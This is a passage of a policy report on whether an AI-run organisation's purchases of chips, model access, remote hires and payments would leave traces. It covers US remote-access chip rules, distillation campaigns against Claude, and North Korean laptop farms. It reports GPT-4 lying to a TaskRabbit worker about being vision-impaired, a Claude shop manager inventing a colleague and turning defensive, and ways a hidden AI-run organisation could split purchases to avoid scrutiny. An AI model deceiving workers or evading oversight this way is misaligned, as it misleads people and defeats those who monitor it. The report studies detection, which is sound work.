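A different approach succeeded, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security gradually attached more conditions to the sale of chips. The bureau had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that position, a chip that stayed in Malaysia had not been exported to China, even if someone in China was using it. The bureau could still regulate the sale of the chip, however.

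Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company's data center is elsewhere. After the government stopped enforcing the wider chip rule of January 2025, some exporters doubted whether this requirement still applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it did. The guidance was about who received the chips, so a Malaysian company with a Malaysian parent could still buy them and rent them to a Chinese customer.

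Under a chip export rule from January 2026, the bureau also considered whether the company receiving the chips had know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

The bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and closes much of the remaining gap. Its main provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that will give "significant" computing power to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides on applications case by case.

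Before November, a server maker could ship 5,000 chips to a Japanese cloud provider without a licence because the buyer was Japanese, even if the provider planned to rent most of them to a Chinese company. Now the server maker has to find out who the provider's customers are and who owns them. It breaks the law if it ships without a licence while knowing about the rental plan.

The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, which need about a megawatt of power. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be at least three times the threshold, since each is more powerful than an H100. But because TPP measures speed and not how long the chips are used, a customer could rent 700 H100s for years and stay below the threshold.

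An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several of its buildings, because the rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute they rent to Chinese customers from the rest.

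The seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness that the use is highly probable, and officials can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A server maker that never asks who will rent the chips is therefore taking a risk.

The rule can apply even if the chips never move again, because US export regulations treat a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. If the Japanese provider starts with Japanese customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese one, that change of use needs a licence too. The same applies if the provider bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The bureau has extended a control on goods to a service by making the permitted use of each chip depend on who rents it, without declaring computing power to be an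 export.

Data centers that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau can make it hard for the owner of a machine in Japan to buy the next generation of chips, but it cannot shut the machine down. The threat of restrictions is therefore serious for a cloud company that intends to grow, but much weaker for an operator that has bought all the chips it expects to need.

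The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. To apply this exemption honestly, a provider has to know what its customer is running. Without monitoring, the provider would have to rely on the customer's description, which has the same weakness as an end-user statement.

### Objections to the rule

In an article published six months before the rule, Tan expected buyers to evade any such control by splitting their work among several data centers. This is fairly hard for someone training a large model. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of peak speed, a developer would need about 32,500 H100s. To keep every rental below 760 H100s, it would have to use more than 40 data centers and coordinate them over ordinary internet connections. The rental might still break the rule if those connections made the sites "linked",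 but none of the providers would know about the others.

Running a finished model is much easier to split among providers than training one. Many models fit on a single server, and each copy can work independently, so a customer could spread thousands of copies among dozens of providers with little loss. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). An AI-run organisation that only needed to run models could also divide its rentals among many providers without breaking a rule, perhaps just to get the best price.

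Hidden ownership is a harder problem for the rule. A shell company can conceal who is behind a rental, and a virtual private network can conceal where the users are. The rule requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate direct and indirect ownership, but they have to rely on company registers and what the customer tells them. Who owns Megaspeed is still disputed after two years of attention from governments and reporters. Unlike a company registrar, a provider deals with the customer every day, so a support technician may notice if the supposed customer is in Jakarta but all the technical questions come from engineers in Shanghai. Whether the technician reports this depends on the provider, which would lose the contract by doing so.

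Providers also bear most of the cost of the checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security already struggles to check exported goods, so it can hardly vet cloud customers itself. Tan warns that the burden could push foreign data centers towards Chinese chips, though Chinese suppliers were too short of chips in the spring of 2026 to export many. The threshold spares small customers, which should reduce the burden. But by early December SemiAnalysis was tracking $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That suggests providers are taking the rule seriously, but the figure includes both business that Chinese customers have lost for good and business that may only be waiting for a licence.

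Other governments may resent an American agency deciding whom a data center on their soil can serve. China has objected most loudly. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The threat is credible because China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets and restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to expanded US export controls.

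The bureau calls the rule a "logical extension" of existing controls, and its press release (2026) presents it as bringing remote access into line with the rules on shipments. The principle is not new, since the United States has restricted what foreign companies may do with American chips for years, but that will not persuade a government that already disliked it. The bureau also warns in the rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The warning may get them to cooperate, but it probably won't change their opinion.

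Tan's further objection, which matters more for detection, is that blocking a Chinese company from renting from an American provider could deprive US intelligence agencies of a way to learn about its work. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the agencies collect information from providers about foreigners abroad, and Tan suspects that Chinese companies mostly rent in other countries because they already know this. American officials faced a similar choice over Khan in the 1970s. A provider could lessen the conflict by keeping good records of a customer while deciding whether to stop serving it, but the records are useful only if someone reads them.

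### American customers

The test in the November rule is where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The rule requires no further inquiry into an AI-run organisation that is based in Texas and has no foreign parent. Such an organisation could rent 100,000 chips without reaching any threshold in section 744.24.

The rule does create one new record of American companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They don't need one to ship to companies with American headquarters or parents, but they must report these shipments. The bureau would therefore learn if the Texas organisation bought chips for a site in Malaysia, but not if the organisation rented chips in Texas, or in Malaysia from a provider that already had them.

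The bureau has little authority over chips in American data centers, since even a sale to a foreign company's US subsidiary is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change this for foreign customers by defining remote access as an export. The bureau could then require providers in the United States and abroad to verify that each customer either had a licence or did not need one. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Tan reports that a revised version had passed the House by May 2026, and it also needs the Senate's approval. The Act would not help with the Texas organisation, because giving an American company access to a computer in the United States would still not be an export.

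Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026, and one of them, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give American companies legal clarity. Some providers are presumably unsure whether they may share what they know about a customer. The sponsors had China and other foreign adversaries in mind, and a provider worried about a lawful American customer would still need to explain what misuse it suspected.

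A KYC scheme like Egan and Heim's could cover American customers if Congress wanted it to, since a threshold of compute works the same way in any country. It would put the Texas organisation on a list of large users, and no outsider has such a list now. But the organisation would pass the check. The company and its directors would be real, and its staff would describe its business honestly, because they might not know that its AI systems had begun to pursue something else. The provider might notice that the organisation was renting far more compute than its business seemed to need, but the employee most likely to notice is the account manager, who is paid to sell more compute.

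## What do purchases of model access and software reveal?

A cloud provider that rents out chips can measure how heavily customers use them, but it usually doesn't know what for. A company that sells API access runs the model itself, so customers have to send it their questions, documents and code. If an AI-run organisation used such a model to decide what to buy, the provider's records might include the organisation's reasons for its purchases.

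### What the provider sees and keeps

Suppose a company opens an account with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The company gives a name and a way to pay, and gets a secret key that identifies the account. Its software sends the key with every request, along with the text for Claude to process. Anthropic's computers produce the answer and measure the length of the text and the answer to calculate the bill. Anthropic can therefore see the account, time, internet address and full content of each request.

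How long requests and answers are kept depends on the provider and the contract. In 2025 OpenAI normally kept those sent through its API for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though approved customers could arrange to have none stored. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to keep material for up to two years if its systems had flagged that material as breaking the rules. Both companies' terms ruled out training models on business customers' material by default and limited what staff could read, except when investigating abuse. Companies keep billing records longer because they need them for their accounts, so an investigator looking a year later may be able to find out how much a customer spent but not what it asked.

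A court can order a provider to keep chat records that it would otherwise delete. A US judge ordered OpenAI to do this in May 2025, because The New York Times wanted the records as evidence in a copyright case.

API access is as easy to withdraw as rented compute. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction on Fable 5 began on 12 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Uren writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) that the controls effectively stopped everyone from using the models until the government lifted them at the end of the month.

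### How copying campaigns came to light

The best-documented detections concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distil them to copy abilities that would cost far more to develop independently.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of doing this to Claude, which Anthropic does not sell in China. It reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

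Anthropic identified each company from different clues. DeepSeek's accounts sent requests in identical patterns and with coordinated timing, and some shared a payment method. Technical data attached to the requests led Anthropic to specific researchers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation, but similar data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

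A single request would have revealed little. In Anthropic's example, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which any business might do. The company became suspicious when it received variations of such a request tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

The number of requests from each account could also look ordinary. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gave figures for that campaign and several others. Dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts and days gives a rough daily average per account.

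| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, as described in the June letter | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, one part of its campaign | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
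| Alibaba, at its peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |

An office worker could easily send 26 requests in a day. These averages assume every account was active throughout, so they understate how busy the accounts that Anthropic didn't ban early were. Even so, a provider that examined one account at a time could have missed most of this activity.

The September report attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. That period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the totals can't be added. The later figure averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day, compared with 640,000 in the letter. Either the campaign sped up over the summer or Anthropic's first investigation missed much of it.

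Other developers have reported similar campaigns. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one with more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. The requests included an instruction about the language Gemini should reason in, and covered so many subjects that Google suspected an attempt to copy its reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time, but it doesn't say who was behind it.

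OpenAI sent a memo about DeepSeek to a US House of Representatives committee in February 2026, saying it had detected new methods of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). In a passage that Just Security quotes, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically.

### How long it took and who found out

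Anthropic's February account gives no start date for the campaigns. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) dates DeepSeek's copying of American models to late 2024 at the latest, and Moonshot's to mid-2025. If that is right, DeepSeek had been copying them for over a year before Anthropic told the public.

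The advisory's dates may be unreliable, however. It says DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release those models until August and September 2025.

Some people heard about the campaigns before the public did. OpenAI had been raising concerns privately since shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical clues with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. The public found out when a company chose to disclose the campaigns, or when a journalist saw a letter or memo meant for politicians.

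No outsider has counted the exchanges. Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it cites the campaigns when arguing for chip export controls, which it has long supported. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter. The accounts from OpenAI, Google and the US agencies make large-scale copying hard to doubt, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' records. The public evidence is weaker for the exact totals and for the accusations against particular companies.

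Finding a campaign did not always end it. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group of accounts. Zhipu gave up on Fable because of its stronger safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and resellers compare their records, because the copiers deliberately spread their work among several of them. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described the leading companies' efforts against misuse more generally as having "mixed success", and pointed out that the companies also want their products to be easy to use.

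All these campaigns broke the providers' terms of service, which gave the providers a reason to investigate and ban accounts. The law helped less because export controls do not cover this kind of copying, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune. An AI-run organisation that had one account in its own name and used Claude to plan its purchases and answer its email would give the provider no reason to investigate, even though the provider might hold a written record of the drift.

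### When someone else holds the account

A company can buy access to a model without dealing with the model's developer. Suppose a software firm builds a customer-service tool on Claude and sells it to a thousand businesses. Anthropic has an account for the software firm, but it may know nothing about those businesses. Other firms forward requests to many models, so a customer needs only one account. These arrangements are often legal, and a buyer may choose one just because it is convenient.

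There is also a market in unauthorised access. Uren describes a supply chain that sells American models to people in China, where the developers don't offer them. The customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and some pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing requests from campaigns to copy models with requests from unrelated customers. According to Anthropic's September report, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax.

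Some people may not know whose model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as their own models' output. Google found that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own model, relied on commercial APIs.

Resale hides the user's name, but the provider can still read what the user writes. One Moonshot customer had uploaded surveillance data about a single person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and Anthropic judged that the customer probably belonged to the Chinese military. In another case, requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Anthropic contained working passwords for a Russian government database. Neither customer had knowingly sent Anthropic anything. Khan's suppliers could learn much less about Libya from a delivery address in Dubai.

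But Anthropic was already investigating the companies that forwarded these requests, and the users happened to include identifying material. A user who asked only for help with a spreadsheet would probably remain unidentified.

Resellers keep records too, sometimes without telling their customers. Some sell these records to AI developers as training data, and Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought conversations with Claude in this way. In principle, a journalist or researcher could also buy them, but the records would contain strangers' private conversations, and a seller who had deceived its customers might deceive the buyer as well.

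On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that cyberattacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The NCSC based its warning on reports of attacks from organisations across several sectors. The tools are easy to notice now because they generate so much activity on the victim's network, though the agency warns that future ones may be quieter. So the victims noticed what the attackers did with a model, and Martin reports no case in which someone spotted the purchase first.

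### Models that anyone can download

An organisation that uses an open-weight model needs no account with its developer. The website that hosts the files may record the download, but the record shows only that someone at a certain internet address took a copy. That person can pass the files to others, and the developer can neither withdraw the copies nor see the requests that users later send to the model. Even the repealed US control on model weights exempted these models.

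The US agencies list OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied from, but OpenAI has published that model's weights. Moonshot could therefore have run it on its own computers and collected its answers without sending OpenAI any requests.

The organisation still needs compute to run the model, but often not much. A model's weights take up roughly this much memory:

Memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

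Two standard servers, with eight H100s each, are enough to run DeepSeek's R1. The model's weights consist of 671 billion numbers, called parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at about one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single server has 640 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 16 H100s use about 22 kilowatts, or about as much power as 20 American homes. Sixteen H100s are also about 2 percent of the 760 at which the November 2026 rule on remote access begins to apply to Chinese customers. Running many copies at once would require more chips, but an organisation could add them gradually.

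In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. An organisation that needs the most capable model must therefore still get it from one of a few companies, and may have to prove its identity. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, and by September it had seen no attempts to distil them. But a model some months old can handle most office work, including choosing suppliers and placing orders, so API access works as a chokepoint mainly for buyers who need the newest abilities. Each good open-weight release reduces the number of such buyers.

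Copying campaigns speed this up. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published open-weight models. When one of them trains a model on Claude's outputs and publishes it, people who have never had an Anthropic account can download some of Claude's abilities. Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to the copy.

### Licences, apps and web addresses

Ordinary software often sends data back to its maker. It may contact the maker's server to confirm that the customer has a valid licence, and many programs automatically send data about how people use them, known as telemetry. Outsiders can't see this data, but they have a better chance of learning something from records of what an organisation offers to the public.

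| Record | What it can show | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Licence check | Number of copies and roughly where they run | The vendor |
| Telemetry | Features in use, program version, crashes | The vendor, unless the customer has turned it off |
| App-store entry | Developer's name and its other apps | Anyone, but only the store sees the payment details |
| Domain registration | When someone registered a web address and through which company | Anyone, though the owner's name is often hidden |
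| Certificate log | Web addresses that have received an encryption certificate | Anyone |

Companies that run app stores can connect accounts that look separate from outside. Uren's newsletter reports that Microsoft removed 119 malicious Edge browser extensions, which came from more than 90 developer accounts but shared servers and some of their code.

Public records can also help outsiders follow up on a provider's findings. Anthropic's September report linked at least ten dating app brands to one operation that used Claude, and listed some of the operation's app names and web addresses. A researcher could look these up in public records and perhaps find related ones. Without the report, the researcher would have had little reason to connect the ten brands.

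None of this helps much in finding out what an organisation buys. Domain records may reveal which company handles its email, but a subscription to accounting or design software usually leaves no public record.

### Whether digital purchases leave thinner traces

Buying access to a model often leaves a more detailed trace with the provider than a shipment leaves with customs, even though nothing crosses a border. A customs declaration describes a crate in a few words, whereas Anthropic had the full text of the requests and could watch MiniMax change its plans within a day. But the provider may not keep that text for long.

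Outsiders may see no trace of these purchases. Reporters found the gap in Megaspeed's chips because they could get customs data without asking Nvidia or Megaspeed. Nobody publishes similar data on API purchases, and satellites can't photograph them. A regulator can demand a provider's logs if it has legal grounds and knows which provider to ask, but a journalist has to wait for a leak or an announcement. Providers have commercial reasons to announce that a competitor is copying their models, but few reasons to publish anything about a customer that pays and follows the rules, and their privacy terms would normally prevent it.

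## What does hiring people remotely leave behind?

An AI-run organisation can do most of its business through software, but it still needs people to visit the building, sign the lease, receive the servers and meet inspectors. It can find these people online and never meet them. But they will remember what they were asked to do, and hiring them usually creates records outside the organisation.

The best evidence on covert remote work comes from North Korea, which has placed thousands of IT workers at foreign companies under false names. The UN estimates that this work brings in up to $600 million a year, according to Fortune (2025).

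### How the scheme works

A North Korean programmer in China who wants a job at a company in Ohio first needs an American identity. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who later pleaded guilty, rented out identities through a website. FBI agent Booth's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for an Arrest Warrant* (2024) describes a spreadsheet that listed about 871 of them. One customer mentioned buying a driver's licence for $80 and a Social Security number for $30.

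The company has to examine the new employee's documents and record them on a government form, the I-9. It may also send the details to E-Verify, a federal system that compares them with government records. According to Booth, E-Verify can't compare the photograph on a driver's licence with the one the state holds, so a forger can put a different photograph beside a real person's details.

Next, the company ships a laptop. If the employee claims to live in the United States, the company will normally ship only to a US address and may block logins from abroad. The programmer therefore pays an American to receive the laptop, connect it to the internet and install remote-access software. He controls it from China, while the company sees a US internet address. Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm. Didenko charged one customer $200 to set up a laptop and $200 a month to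 host it.

The company then reports the wages to the tax and social security authorities under the name of the person whose identity the programmer is using. That person may receive a tax form for a job he never held, and in 2024 the FBI asked anyone who received such a form to report it.

Christina Chapman ran one of the largest known laptop farms from her home in Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) says her clients used 68 stolen identities to get jobs at 309 American companies, and that the scheme brought in more than $17 million. Agents seized over 90 laptops from the house in October 2023. Chapman had attached a note to each one naming the company and the false employee. She had also shipped another 49 devices abroad. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

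### What exposed the workers

Hiring checks missed many of these workers. The security company KnowBe4 put one through a background check, reference checks and four video interviews before hiring him in 2024. It caught him when he loaded malware as soon as his company Mac arrived, according to Security Boulevard's *KnowBe4 Unknowingly Hired Fake North Korean IT Worker* (2024). KnowBe4 owned the machine, so its security software was running on it and detected the malware.

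Another security firm discovered its problem later, in September 2023, when it received a tip that someone had updated a former contractor's LinkedIn page from an internet address linked to North Korean spies. The contractor had left six months earlier. The firm searched its records for other people with the same technical habits and found eight, all former contractors who, like the first, had come through staffing agencies. Booth reports that three of the nine identities matched computers in Chapman's house.

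In a third case, the first clue was a laptop sent to the home of an identity theft victim by a company where the victim had never worked. The victim later warned a different company that it had hired an impostor, who had passed a background check and three video interviews there. That company fired the impostor, but somebody had already spent his relocation bonus on online shopping.

Booth does not explain what led the FBI to Chapman. Fox News reports, without giving a source, that investigators noticed dozens of remote employees with the same Arizona address. That is plausible, since every employer that shipped a laptop there would have had the address on file.

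The work was entirely digital, but investigators could find, count and trace the laptops. One laptop connected two networks. In September 2023 a customer of Didenko's had it sent to a farm in Virginia. Nobody there had set it up by early October, so the customer had it forwarded to Chapman. Agents searched her house three weeks later, and Didenko's messages about the parcel helped to link his business to North Korea. As with Khan's centrifuge parts, the laptops helped more in extending investigations than in starting them, although the misdirected laptop is an exception.

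The employment records were less useful as an early warning. Between 2 January and 13 March 2024, six companies submitted E-Verify requests for the same identity-theft victim. Few people start six jobs in ten weeks, and a federal database held all six requests. But Booth presents the requests as evidence that investigators collected, not as the reason the investigators became suspicious.

### Smaller farms

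In June 2025 the Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states. Agents had made eight of the searches the previous October. In one of the schemes behind the searches, workers had used more than 80 Americans' identities to get jobs at over 100 companies. The Justice Department (2026) announced another round of searches on 13 October 2026, at more than 40 sites in Texas, and charges against 14 people in a scheme that involved more than 70 companies.

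Dividing the number of devices by the number of sites shows a change.

| Search | Sites | Devices seized | Devices per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman's home, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 | More than 90 |
| Three states, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 | About 9 |
| Fourteen states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 | About 7 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 | Fewer than 5 |

Some of the sites were only suspected farms, and agents may have raided the biggest ones first. But the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes the same shift and attributes it to the workers, who now use more farms with fewer laptops in each so that they lose less in any one raid. A courier is also more likely to notice a house with 90 laptops than one with four, which could belong to a family.

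The raids have not ended the scheme. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the Texas operation, expects it to have a limited and mostly local effect (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). The people charged in October allegedly got jobs this way from 2019 to 2025 and were paid about $3 million. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, could not establish whether the charges were connected to the Texas searches.

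### When the employer is the one in disguise

In all these cases, the worker hid their identity from a real company that would have wanted to know it. With an AI-run organisation, the employer would be the one hiding. That makes detection harder, because an employer has more ways to check a worker than a worker has to check an employer. KnowBe4 could demand references and monitor its own laptop, whereas a freelancer can look at the client's website and see whether the money arrives.

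North Korea's American helpers are a closer comparison, because they themselves work for a hidden employer. According to the FBI, North Korean teams now pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, ship packages, give fingerprints and take urine tests. They advertise some of this work on ordinary job boards and use invented companies and official-looking documents to make the requests credible. They often say the client is an Eastern European displaced by the war in Ukraine. Some teams get a job at a Western company and then pay a freelancer in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it, so the freelancer and the company are both wrong about whom they are dealing with.

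These helpers have not been very good witnesses. Someone the authorities had not identified recruited Chapman through LinkedIn in 2020, according to Michigan Public (2025), and she told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved. She had an obvious reason to say so, but it may be true. Other helpers knew more. Kejia Wang of New Jersey travelled to China to meet the people he worked for, and he and five other Americans together received at least $696,000. A court later sentenced him to nine years.

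In March 2024 Didenko, or someone using his name and contact details, reported his customers to a tip line, offering contacts for programmers who were probably North Korean. But Didenko had told a customer a year earlier that he first heard about North Korean clients in 2022, and he had kept renting out accounts in the meantime.

An AI-run organisation acting lawfully would leave fewer clues than North Korea does. Most of the clues above came from using stolen identities and trying to make someone in China appear to be in America, which a real company hiring under its own name doesn't need to do.

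### What an employer has to file

A real American company needs an employer number from the IRS before it can run a payroll, and the application must name a human being as the "responsible party". The company also registers with the state for unemployment tax. Its later filings depend on whom it hires and how it pays them.

| Person hired | What the company files or keeps | Other records |
|---|---|---|
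| Employee in the United States | I-9 on file, new-hire report to the state, yearly wage statement | Tax and social security authorities hold the wage record |
| American contractor paid directly | Form 1099-NEC, if payments reach $2,000 in 2026 | The contractor gets a copy |
| American contractor paid through a platform | Usually nothing | The platform reports contractors who earn enough |
| Contractor working abroad | Usually only a form on file that certifies foreign status | The contractor's own tax return, if there is one |

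Suppose the AI-run company in Texas has 20 American employees and pays 500 freelancers abroad. The government receives 20 wage statements each year and may receive nothing about the 500 freelancers. The wage statements show only names and amounts, not what work was done. US law also makes tax returns confidential, so a journalist can't look up this information.

The filings would help a regulator who already had questions, because they name people to interview. The regulator would start with the "responsible party", but that person might not know what the company's AI systems are doing.

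### What freelance platforms record

A freelance platform keeps a fuller record than the tax office. It stores the job advert, the bids, the messages and often the finished work. It also handles the money, usually by holding the client's payment in escrow until the freelancer reaches an agreed stage. One Californian platform that Booth describes requires users to do business under their own names and forbids them from misleading it about where they are or who owns their business.

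The platforms in his affidavit also checked identity documents, and one did video interviews. Didenko's files contained scripts for passing them. These checks focus on the freelancer, and so does tax reporting. EU rules require platforms to tell tax authorities what each freelancer earned, but not which clients paid.

Outsiders can see some of a client's hiring history. Upwork, for example, shows freelancers how much a client has spent on the site and how many people it has hired. A researcher with an account could notice a client that hires far more people than its business seems to need. But investigators need legal grounds to demand the client's messages from the platform, and those messages would show what the jobs were for. A client can also hire through several platforms, and each platform sees only its own records.

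### AI systems that hire people

In the best-known early case, before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could acquire resources. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve it. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the website for the model, so the test showed that the model could deceive a worker but not that it could hire one unaided.

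In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model could email staff at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and pay someone by the hour to restock the shelves. Everyone involved knew the manager was an AI.

A commercial marketplace has also existed since early 2026. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* invites AI agents to hire people to inspect a shop, collect a package or document an event, with the payment held in escrow. In December 2026 the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles of people offering to work, but the number of jobs that agents have commissioned could be far smaller. People can also post jobs on the site, so a worker can't assume that the client is an AI.

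### What a hired person notices

The TaskRabbit worker noticed something odd within a few messages, but one lie reassured him. He had no later dealings with the client, and so no chance to catch it in another lie.

The staff at Andon Labs were better placed to notice a mistake. The model running the shop described a conversation about restocking with a colleague of theirs called Sarah, who did not exist. When an employee pointed this out, the model became defensive and threatened to find another supplier. The staff recognised the mistake because they knew who worked there and dealt with the model repeatedly. An organisation that hires a new person for each job gives nobody that chance, even if it does so only because freelancers are cheap.

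Dividing the work has the same effect. Suppose the Texas company wants to put servers in a rented building. One freelancer photographs the building, a courier receives the crates, and an electrician installs the power supply. Each does an ordinary job for a client who pays on time. Even the staff at SCOPE, who all worked in one factory, did not realise they were making centrifuge parts.

Some jobs are harder to divide. The person who signs the lease may also sign the electricity contract and the insurance policy, and she is legally responsible for what she signs. She can compare the documents and ask what the building is for. A landlord or a bank may ask her the same thing, and she will have to answer. This makes her a much better witness than the courier, as long as she wants to know. The FBI has found North Korean teams looking for helpers who won't ask questions, and other employers can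 do the same.

Even a suspicious worker needs something definite to report. The FBI can publish a list of warning signs of North Korean schemes because it has years of cases to draw on and a crime to look for. But it says that no single sign is reliable and that aggressive screening would harm many innocent remote workers. A courier who finds her client's messages a little strange has no such list, and the client may have done nothing illegal.

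## Are payments the common chokepoint for digital purchases?

Payment is the strongest candidate for a digital counterpart to customs, if one exists. Most online sellers want to be paid through a bank or card network, so an organisation's bank may know about all of its purchases, while a courier, a landlord or a cloud provider knows about only one. The best evidence on whether payment is a chokepoint comes from research on email spam.

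### Following spam to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues tried to find out which part of a spammer's business was hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. Their software visited the sites, grouped similar pages and matched them to 45 sales programmes for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. These programmes run the shops and pay spammers a commission for bringing in customers.

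A single sale could involve companies in half a dozen countries. One Viagra advertisement, sent by a network of hijacked computers, led to a web address registered in Russia and a shop on a server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey and the shop's bank was in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days after the order.

The researchers had to buy products to identify the banks. A card payment passes from the customer's bank to the shop's bank, called the acquiring bank, through a network such as Visa. Customers don't normally learn which acquiring bank a shop uses, but the company that issued the researchers' prepaid Visa cards gave them the transaction records. They attempted 120 purchases, each with a new card, and spent no more than $277 on any programme. The card network authorised 76 orders, 56 payments went through, and 49 products arrived.

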